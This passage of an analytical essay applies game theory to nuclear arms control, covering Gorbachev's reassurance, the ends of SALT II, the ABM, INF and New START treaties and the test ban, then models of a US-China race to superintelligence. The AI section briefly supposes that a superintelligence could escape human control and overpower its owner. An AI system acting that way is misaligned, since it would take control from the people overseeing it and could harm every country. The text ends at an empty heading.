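Recent work on reassurance offers a way around the narrow range in the table. A government's gains and losses from domestic reform mostly do not depend on how its rival responds, so a security seeker can make a very large gesture at home with little fear of exploitation. The gesture is informative if an aggressive government would be less likely to make it.

Before the INF Treaty, Gorbachev let more people emigrate, loosened censorship and, in December 1986, freed the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. Shultz later wrote that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. Suppose Washington thought there was a 70 per cent chance that Moscow was expansionist, and expected such reforms from 20 per cent of expansionist governments and 60 per cent of security-seeking ones. The reforms would then have cut its estimate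 to 44 per cent. That would make the next treaty easier to sign, though it would not justify disarming.

The argument depends on the link between domestic and foreign aims. A ruler might free the economy to pay for a stronger army, and some of Gorbachev's early critics suspected he wanted only a temporary respite.

### Did American strength force the concessions?

Many American conservatives credit Reagan's policy of "peace through strength" with ending the Cold War, an account The New Republic describes and disputes. On this view, the Pershing II deployment gave Moscow a reason to trade away its SS-20s, and the cost of the arms race left the Soviet Union unable to hold out.

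Politburo records support this view. At a meeting on 8 October 1986, which National Review quotes from *Der Spiegel*, Gorbachev said that "the arms race is overloading our economy" and called for concessions on medium-range missiles. Holloway quotes a similar warning from the preparations for Reykjavik, that the race was "already at the limit of our possibilities". After the summit, however, Gorbachev told colleagues that Washington was wrong to think it could exhaust the Soviet Union, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. He had an incentive to stress the economic strain before the summit, to win support for concessions, and to play it down afterwards, to show that he had not given in to pressure.

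The records also give only a partial account of Gorbachev's reasons. On 16 April 1987, two days after giving way on shorter-range missiles, he told the Politburo that his conversation with Shultz had been "good but empty". According to the National Security Archive, he did not mention the concession.

The timing counts against the strongest version of the argument. Moscow left the talks when the American missiles arrived in 1983. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's hostility had backfired. Gorbachev separated the INF talks from missile defence when his fear of SDI was fading. Economic strain explains why he wanted a cheaper arms race, but not why he gave up the SS-23, which was already paid for and expensive to destroy.

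NATO's deployment was probably still necessary for this treaty. Without it, the United States would have had no comparable missiles to trade, and Soviet leaders would have had less to fear from keeping theirs. But it could not produce a treaty until the Soviet Union had a leader willing to make the trade.

The more an observer believes that pressure forced Gorbachev to make concessions, the less reassuring that observer should find them. Suppose Washington sees a 50 per cent chance that Moscow is expansionist and a 50 per cent chance that it seeks only security, and expects a security seeker to make a certain concession 80 per cent of the time. If only 10 per cent of expansionists would make it, the concession lowers the estimated chance that Moscow is expansionist to 11 per cent. If economic pressure would force 60 per cent of expansionists to make it, the estimate falls only to 43 per cent.

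### Which reading fits?

The spiral model predicts this episode best. Washington mostly dismissed Soviet gestures that gave up little and responded to those that gave up more, and the treaty removed the American weapon that Soviet leaders feared most. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg 1999) likewise argues that growing trust helps explain how the Cold War ended. Both sides' willingness to give up important weapons also fits a stag hunt, although the United States never matched the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing.

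A prisoner's dilemma would explain the heavy inspections and Washington's habit of asking for more after each concession. It explains less well why Gorbachev agreed to include a missile whose declared range put it outside the treaty's limits. The problem of inspection only partly explains the timing, because Moscow's willingness to admit inspectors changed more than monitoring technology did.

Deadlock is harder to dismiss, because the breakthrough followed a change of leader. Perhaps Brezhnev and Andropov preferred a Europe with missiles on both sides to one with none, and Gorbachev did not. But Gromyko's case suggests that views within the old leadership had changed too. He had been foreign minister when Moscow deployed the SS-20s, yet at the October 1986 meeting he called their deployment "a major error in our European policy". He may have been adapting to a new superior. If he meant it,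 at least one of the old leaders had learned from the arrival of the Pershing IIs that mutual arming was worse for Moscow than he had expected.

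## Why did the treaties end?

The Partial Test Ban is still in force, but SALT II, the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty are not. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear forces, is no longer in force either. Governments that left these agreements usually said that the other side had cheated, that they needed a weapon the treaty banned, or that the other side's missile defences had upset the nuclear balance.

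### SALT II: one bomber too many

On 3 January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II. The treaty needed 67 votes and probably did not have them even before the invasion. The invasion made senators more suspicious of Soviet aims, though it had nothing to do with missile launchers.

Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, yet he kept within its limits for more than five years. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer be guided by them, citing Soviet violations. His main example was the SS-25, a mobile ICBM. The treaty allowed each side one new type of ICBM, and Washington counted the SS-25 as a second. Moscow called it an update of an older missile. Both sides knew the missile existed, so they mostly disagreed about whether the treaty allowed it, although Moscow had also encrypted the missile's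 test data.

In November 1986 the United States fitted one more B-52 bomber with cruise missiles, exceeding SALT II's ceiling of 1,320. The Soviet Union said it would stay within the limits for the time being. Neither side rushed to build, and a year later they signed the INF Treaty, so the end of SALT II did not set off a spiral.

### The ABM Treaty: leaving without an accusation

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea, which might soon have a few long-range missiles. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

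President Putin called the American decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force. In 2018 Putin presented new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

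The United States later placed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at a single site. It wanted the freedom to defend the whole country and to develop new systems. If the defenders fire four interceptors at each incoming warhead, 44 can engage 11. Stopping 11 warheads would hardly matter if a first strike left Russia with 155, but it would matter a great deal if the strike left only 15. Russia therefore had reason to fear mainly what the defence might become. President Trump added to that reason in January 2025, when he ordered work on a national shield, with interceptors in space, against attacks from major powers as well as smaller ones.

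### The 9M729 and the INF Treaty

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile to a range the INF Treaty banned. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. American intelligence officials said Russia had hidden the violation by running two series of tests. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so Russia first tested the 9M729 to its full range from a fixed launcher. It then tested the missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Neither series looked illegal alone, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile of banned range.

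Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and canister, but observers could not determine the missile's range by looking at them. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The United States suspended the treaty in February and left on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested its own ground-launched cruise missile.

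The United States says Russia began the tests in 2008, eleven years before the United States could legally respond in kind. With the payoffs used earlier, the threat of a response that late deters cheating only if a government's annual weight on the future, d, is at least 0.94. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, but continuing them might not have helped, since inspectors had only ever visited listed sites.

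The cheating was probably real, and NATO governments accepted the American accusation. But both sides had also lost interest in the ban. Putin complained in 2007 that Russia's neighbours were allowed to build missiles that Russia was not. American officials made the same complaint about China, most of whose ground-launched missiles fell within the banned ranges. A government that valued the treaty highly might have tried harder to save it, as Washington did with the ABM Treaty when it waited six years for Moscow to admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal.

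### New START: suspension and expiry

New START held each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them.

Putin suspended New START on 21 February 2023. Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases, and Putin said that the West had helped and that it was absurd to let Americans inspect them. He also wanted British and French weapons counted, a demand Gorbachev had dropped at Reykjavik. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) adds American missile defence to these reasons. Despite the suspension, Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits, and the United States made a similar promise.

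New START could not be renewed again because it permitted only one five-year extension, which the two governments had used in 2021 (DiNanno, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, 2026). In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides observe the treaty's limits for another year. Trump first called this a good idea, but later told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

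Trump called New START "a badly negotiated deal" that Russia was violating, according to To Vima's *New START expires but Washington and Moscow keep talking*. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States also objected that the treaty left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about China. France blamed Russia's suspension of the treaty.

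### What has followed

On the day New START expired, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that American and Russian negotiators had informally agreed to observe the treaty's limits for at least six months. According to Naharnet's *Russia, US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start soon*, the Kremlin's spokesman replied that he could hardly imagine an informal extension. Six days later, according to Liang, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

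This is conditional restraint, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but neither side can now monitor it well. Satellites can count launchers but not the warheads on them, and both countries have missiles with room for more. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster if Washington started a race to do so. DiNanno said the United States also had spare capacity that the president could order into use. *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites Russia's envoy in Geneva as saying that this capacity was why Washington let the treaty lapse. DiNanno's remark gives the charge some support.

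In late September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). In December, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) found no negotiations under way in any format.

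### The test ban that never came into force

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. It comes into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests, or that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. China signed but has not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

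Even so, the last announced tests were in 1990 for the Soviet Union, 1992 for the United States and 1996 for China. The CTBT has coincided with a longer pause in declared testing than any Cold War treaty did.

That pause is now in doubt. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that a different department tests warheads, and that later official statements left unclear whether he meant explosions. Washington says China set off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The public evidence includes a seismic event of magnitude 2.75, according to *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) puts the alleged yield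 at 10 tons. The treaty's designers planned its monitoring network around explosions of about a kiloton, a hundred times larger.

In October 2026 American officials called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". That month, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described an American experiment to improve the detection of muffled tests, the problem Albert Latter had raised in the 1950s. American and Chinese officials have discussed the dispute, and CNN reported that they had considered visits to each other's nuclear sites, though Chinese officials denied having proposed any. The monitoring network can miss tests of 10 tons, but a country could learn much less from them than from the large tests the network would catch.

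### Cheating, freedom to build, or fear of defences?

| Ending | Hidden cheating | Wish for freedom to build | Fear of defences | Prediction that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SALT II, 1986** | Mostly a dispute over rules | American bombers and missiles | Little | Deadlock, with some spiral |
| **ABM Treaty, 2002** | None alleged | American missile defence | Russian, and mostly later | Deadlock |
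| **INF Treaty, 2019** | Russian | Both, partly because of other countries | A Russian complaint | Prisoner's dilemma, then deadlock |
| **New START suspension, 2023** | Inspections blocked | Little sign | A stated Russian reason | Spiral and inspection problem |
| **New START expiry, 2026** | An American charge | American, because of Russia and China | A Russian complaint | Deadlock, or bargaining for better terms |
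| **CTBT, never in force** | Alleged, at very low yields | Some in each country | None | Inspection problem, with some deadlock |

More of these treaties ended because a country wanted freedom to build weapons than because a country cheated. Only the INF Treaty ended over a serious hidden violation. The ABM Treaty is the clearest case of deadlock, because the United States left while Russia was complying. The evidence of deadlock in 2026 is weaker. Washington turned down Moscow's offer of a year of limits, but it may still prefer limits to a race and be holding out for a treaty that covers more weapons and countries. Fearon's model predicts delays of this kind.

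Fear of missile defences weakened arms control slowly. It never caused an immediate withdrawal, and it did not stop Russia from signing New START eight years after the ABM Treaty ended. But it gave Russia a reason to develop weapons outside New START's limits, and Washington then cited their exclusion as a flaw in the treaty.

None of the endings looks like a failed stag hunt, in which a government leaves because it expects the other to leave first. In 2026, for example, the United States had Russia's explicit offer to stay within the limits.

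### A third player

China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 by 2025. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection of 1,500 by 2035 and argues that treaties between Washington and Moscow alone are no longer adequate.

If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States, both can be satisfied only if China has none. With 1,550 Russian and 600 Chinese warheads, the United States would build up to 2,150, Russia would match it, the United States would go to 2,750, and each further round would add another 600. If Russia would settle for four-fifths of the American total, the race would stop when the American total, W, equaled 0.8W plus the Chinese total, C, which means W = 5C. That is 3,000 American warheads when China has 600, and 7,500 when it has 1,500.

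This arithmetic matters to a government that insists on parity or plans to hit both rivals' missiles, but not to one that wants only enough surviving warheads to retaliate. A third country therefore makes it harder to escape the deep security dilemma that Jervis described.

A third nuclear power also makes it harder to trust rivals and to retaliate when one of them builds more weapons. A government that is 70 per cent sure of each of two rivals' restraint is only 49 per cent sure of both, if the two decide independently. And if the United States answers a Chinese build-up with more missiles, it also threatens Russia, which may have kept its word.

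China has long refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia cut their arsenals. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the Chinese had asked, "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" He called that "a hard thing", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The United States stockpiles about 3,700 warheads, so after such a cut it would still have more than twice as many as China had in 2025. Xi did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first in his summit statement, which may leave some room for talks.

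The two-player table also leaves out the Senate, which stopped SALT II and the CTBT after presidents had signed them. It treats weapons as separate from everything else the two countries do, though the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine damaged arms control as much as any missile did.

### Is a treaty that lasts thirty years a failure?

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, the INF Treaty thirty-one from its entry into force, and New START fifteen. If a treaty brings a government the same benefit each year, and the government values each year's benefit at d times the previous year's, then a treaty lasting n years is worth a share 1 − dⁿ of a permanent one. If d is 0.9, that share is 96 per cent for thirty years and 79 per cent for fifteen. By that measure, the first two treaties were worth nearly as much to their signatories, at the time of signing, as permanent treaties would have been.

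The calculation leaves out people who care as much about the world after year thirty as about the world today. It also leaves out the treaties' permanent effects. Russia and the United States each have around 5,000 warheads, including retired ones. That is less than a fifth of their peak totals, and neither has rebuilt its old arsenal.

From 2021 New START also had a known end date. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known final round should make cooperation collapse early. Russia stopped the inspections, but as far as American officials could tell, it stayed at or close to the warhead limit until the treaty ended, and so did the United States. Either both governments still hoped for a successor treaty, or neither saw much use in a few hundred extra warheads.

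## How has competition in frontier AI been classified?

Writers on AI have described the competition between the United States and China with most of the labels once used for the nuclear race. They use models to examine whether a government should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people at most or all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people. Many AI researchers think a superintelligence could escape human control and ruin every country, including the one that built it, a danger with no counterpart in the nuclear models.

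Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Its players choose how much care to take, and taking more care slows them down. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) credit it with showing that competition leads players to skimp on safety, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make this worse. Later models are mostly about whether a country should race at all.

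### How a small risk changes the game

Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning alone is worth 10 to a government, shared restraint 6, an even race 3, falling behind 0 and a catastrophe −100. If either country races, there is a chance q of a catastrophe that hits both. The payoffs are then

- R = 6
- T = 10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q
- P = 3(1 − q) − 100q = 3 − 103q
- S = −100q

| q | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust threshold |
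|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 6 | 1.97 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma | none |
| 3% | 6.7 | 6 | −0.09 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma | none |
| 4% | 5.6 | 6 | −1.12 | −4 | Stag hunt | 0.88 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 6 | −2.15 | −5 | Stag hunt | 0.66 |
| 10% | −1 | 6 | −7.3 | −10 | Stag hunt | 0.28 |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when q rises above 4 ÷ 110, or about 3.6 per cent, the point at which the payoff from racing alone (T) equals the payoff from mutual restraint (R). When q is 5 per cent, each government must be about 66 per cent sure of the other's restraint for restraint to be its own better choice.

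The switching point depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning alone is worth 50 instead of 10, the game stays a prisoner's dilemma until q reaches 29 per cent. The harm from falling behind does not affect the switching point, because it appears in neither T nor R, but it greatly increases the trust a government needs. If falling behind is worth −50, the trust threshold at q = 5 per cent rises from 0.66 to 0.97. A government that fears defeat this much will probably race, but it would still keep a treaty it could verify.

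Deadlock is also possible. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. A leader who agreed might value an even race at 8, above shared restraint at 6. With q below about 1.9 per cent, that leader would have no interest in a treaty.

### RAND's two games

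Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, war or loss of control.

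Accelerating alone therefore gains a country

**g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)**

and costs it c. Despite the title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if g is greater than c. If c is greater, it is a coordination game with the stag hunt's two equilibria. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.2, the gain is 2.4, so a shared cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 gives a stag hunt.

In this model the trust threshold is the gain divided by the cost, g ÷ c. At a cost of 3, a government must be 80 per cent confident that the other side will cooperate. If it has no idea what its rival will do, accelerating is still the better choice until the cost is twice the gain. Moving from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt is therefore only the start of a solution, and Abraham and colleagues accept that cooperation would still need ways to share information and verify commitments.

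They also let the game run for many rounds, each with a probability p that AGI does not arrive. Until it does, the countries collect returns from ordinary progress: C each if both keep to the baseline, and F for one that accelerates alone. If each country has to stick to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

**((1 − p) ÷ p)(g − c) < C − F.**

Restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI looks closer. With g at 2.4 and c at 1, a careful pace must yield 0.16 more per round than acceleration if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and 1.4 more if the chance is 50 per cent. The condition is demanding in any case, because customers tend to pay for the most capable systems, so acceleration may well bring higher returns. If AGI is far off and countries can punish a defector by accelerating permanently, restraint is sustainable as long as both earn more in the meantime from shared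 restraint than from racing together.

### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the premises of those who advocate a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these premises are true, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. A system able to overpower the great powers' armed forces could also overpower its owner. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country. The paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, its name for the stag hunt.

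Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. (The printed table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but the text makes clear that they meant the reverse.) These payoffs give a trust threshold of only 1/9, or about 0.11, so they think quite imperfect verification would be enough.

In another example from the same paper, the United States builds superintelligence instead of holding back. It believes that building carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, while holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint. The threshold rises from 11 to 90 per cent mainly because defeat now counts as heavily as extinction, and Katzke and Futerman say that a state concerned above all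 with survival would weigh them equally. Their case for a low threshold holds only if the risk of war and the danger to democracy make racing much worse than a 10 per cent chance of losing control.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, classify AI competition as a stag hunt without assuming any catastrophe. They argue that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, and that both would gain from trade and from avoiding dangerous mistakes. This shows that cooperation is valuable, as it is in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it must also be worth more than winning alone. In the worked example, raising R from 6 to 9 through gains from cooperation would lower the switching point from 3.6 per cent to 0.9 per cent. But these gains count towards R only if a race would end them, and countries can sell each other chips while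 they race.

### When would a pause serve a country's own interest?

Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. Both sides lose C in a catastrophe. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. There is no such risk if the winner paused.

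If its rival is pausing, a country should pause as well when

**C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15)(1 − e^(−B))L − 1.**

Here L is the rival's chance of winning at equal pace, and B measures how much racing helps. B is 0.15 divided by the technical uncertainty, so racing helps less the less clear it is what superintelligence requires. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a country should pause even if its rival races.

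For evenly matched countries, a winner-takes-all prize (W = 1) and the lower of the two levels of uncertainty the paper illustrates, the formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, where a safe win is worth 1 | What happens | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Trust |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever the other does | Safe Harmony |

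A fourth world, Subversion, appears when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries moved at the same pace, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 3. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe. The laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

In the model, a country that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of winning against an equally capable rival that races, which is generous. If that chance were zero, the 1.6 in the table would rise only to 2.3, so a mutual pause would still be stable over a wide range. But Safe Harmony would disappear. A country facing a racing rival would run the same risk of catastrophe whether it raced or paused, and it would have no hope of winning if it paused, so the argument for pausing alone would not survive.

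### If the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns that last point into a general objection to the stag hunt. Two countries each decide when to deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it goes wrong, both suffer a loss of D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
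- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. A country should deploy first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Suppose V is 100, π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 200. Deploying first is worth −60 and being second is worth −100. If D doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to −160 and −200, and deploying first is still better by 40. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

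Fear of a careless rival makes the problem worse. If a government thinks its own system would be safe 60 per cent of the time and its rival's only 50 per cent, a larger D gives it more reason to go first. Tan calls this the saviour premium.

The algebra is right, but it compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy first. If neither deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −60. W. G. Nicholson's 1903 railway memorandum left out the same option. Tan's defence is that the race has already begun, so a rival's acceleration is the default. That may be true, but it is a claim about what to expect from the rival. Tan has shown that the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt can persist however great the danger, so fear alone may not stop a race, but the good equilibrium persists as well.

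The result also depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no risk. Suppose that, in the worked example, one racer creates a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and two create a 10 per cent chance, because each leaves the other less time for safety work. If its rival races, a country now gets −7.3 from racing and −5 from holding back. Each country would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did. Abraham and colleagues list this kind of extra risk among the changes that would alter their game.

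### Deterrence by sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), adds the option of attacking the other side's programme. The model starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which might follow from a breakthrough), repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes risks that build up over time for both countries.

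Surprisingly, repetition makes things worse, although it made cooperation worthwhile in Axelrod's tournaments. A likely explanation is that a wonder weapon could end the game, leaving the loser no later round in which to retaliate.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states are deterred from making an aggressive bid for dominance in AI because they expect their rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a model's training, through cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres. They regard this standoff as the default condition between AI powers.

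A credible threat of this kind lowers T. In the worked example with q at 1 per cent, racing alone is worth 8.9 and shared restraint 6. If sabotage reduces the value of racing alone to 2, then racing alone is worth less on average than shared restraint once the chance of sabotage exceeds 42 per cent, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

The rival must also be willing to attack. If it lets the bid go ahead, it expects a payoff of −1. Suppose a successful attack would leave it with 5 but might start a nuclear war, which it values at −100. Attacking is then better only if the chance of war is below about 6 per cent. The risk might be that low for a covert operation, but probably not for bombing a nuclear power's data centres.

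Critics focus on this weakness. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither country could carry out the necessary attacks without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see some merit in the scheme, since mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but warn that better defences against hackers and spies could leave missile strikes as the only threat left. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research. They add that a country might do so if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba.

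The comparison with the Cold War is also loose. Under MAIM, states threaten to attack before the feared weapon exists, so the policy resembles both superpowers' pre-emptive war plans more than their second-strike forces. Each government would also have to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial progress, and a mistake could start the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent.

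### Testing the premises

| Work | Danger from racing | Winner's advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | A shared cost of any size | Any size | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |
| Root | Added only in the last version | Growth, then wonder weapons | Mutual sabotage, then possible cooperation |
| Katzke and Futerman | War, loss of control, tyranny | Decisive | Stag hunt |
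| Roussel and colleagues | 15% chance of catastrophe | From none to everything | Four worlds |
| Babic and Wong | Plays no part in the ranking | Smaller than the gains from cooperation | Stag hunt |
| Tan | Any size, and the same for both | Nearly everything | Race |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Large | Dominance, unless sabotaged | Deterrence |
| Rendall and colleagues | War and loss of control | Uncertain, but feared | Security dilemma |

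Most of this disagreement is about the chance of catastrophe, the value of winning, and what leaders believe about both. Given the same estimates of these, most of the writers would agree on which game describes the competition. Tan is the main exception, and disagrees about whether a mutual pause is still an option. The works are also not all independent of one another. Leonard Dung is an author of three of those discussed here, and two of Roussel's co-authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

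**Estimates of the chance of catastrophe** rest on expert opinion. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and that between 38 and 51 per cent of about 2,700 researchers put the chance of outcomes this bad at 10 per cent or more. Their own figure of 15 per cent is a judgement based on such surveys, and there is no earlier case to check these estimates against. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large risk to human survival or that they pose none.

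The surveys also cover the danger from AI in general, while the game depends on how much danger racing adds. Some danger would remain even if both governments held back. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let others build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. If shared restraint still left a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, R in the worked example would fall from 6 to 3.9, and the switching point would rise from 3.6 to 5.6 per cent. With a forecast of 5 per cent, the game would then be a prisoner's dilemma again.

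**The winner's advantage** is just as uncertain. Katzke and Futerman explain that it would be decisive only if superintelligence arrived in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and could defeat nuclear deterrents. James Fearon, whose models of arms races appeared earlier, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough quickly. These doubts reduce T and so favour the stag hunt. But a sudden leap would also leave less time to learn how to control the system, so people who doubt the leap have reason to lower q as well. A lower q favours the prisoner's dilemma, so a gradual race could remain one, with much smaller stakes.

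**Leaders' beliefs** matter more than either quantity, because governments act on what they think the payoffs are. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a very high T. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about catastrophe is rising, and cite open letters, polls, safety summits and new government institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and much of it reflects the views of researchers and the public rather than leaders. The same team concedes in *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven) that investment and rhetoric still suggest that the major powers expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

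China's beliefs are harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign in its public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies. But public behaviour is weak evidence against a secret programme. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. Yet China might start to race if it concluded that the United States was racing, which would be a spiral. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, which leaves more room for each side to assume the worst.

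The formal models mostly assume that both governments see the same level of danger. If Washington instead puts the danger, q, at 1 per cent and Beijing puts it at 5, Washington has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma and Beijing those of a stag hunt. In a single round Washington races. Beijing, if it understands this, races too, although it would have kept a treaty that it expected Washington to keep. Both would also race if their beliefs were reversed.

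## What carries over from the nuclear record to AI?

The models of an AI race disagree mostly about payoffs that nobody can yet measure. The nuclear record offers a more practical test, because which weapons the superpowers limited depended largely on a few conditions that anyone can look for. Only some of these conditions hold for AI. Events in 2026 also provide evidence, as governments opened talks and companies delayed some of their own training.

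### Which conditions still hold?

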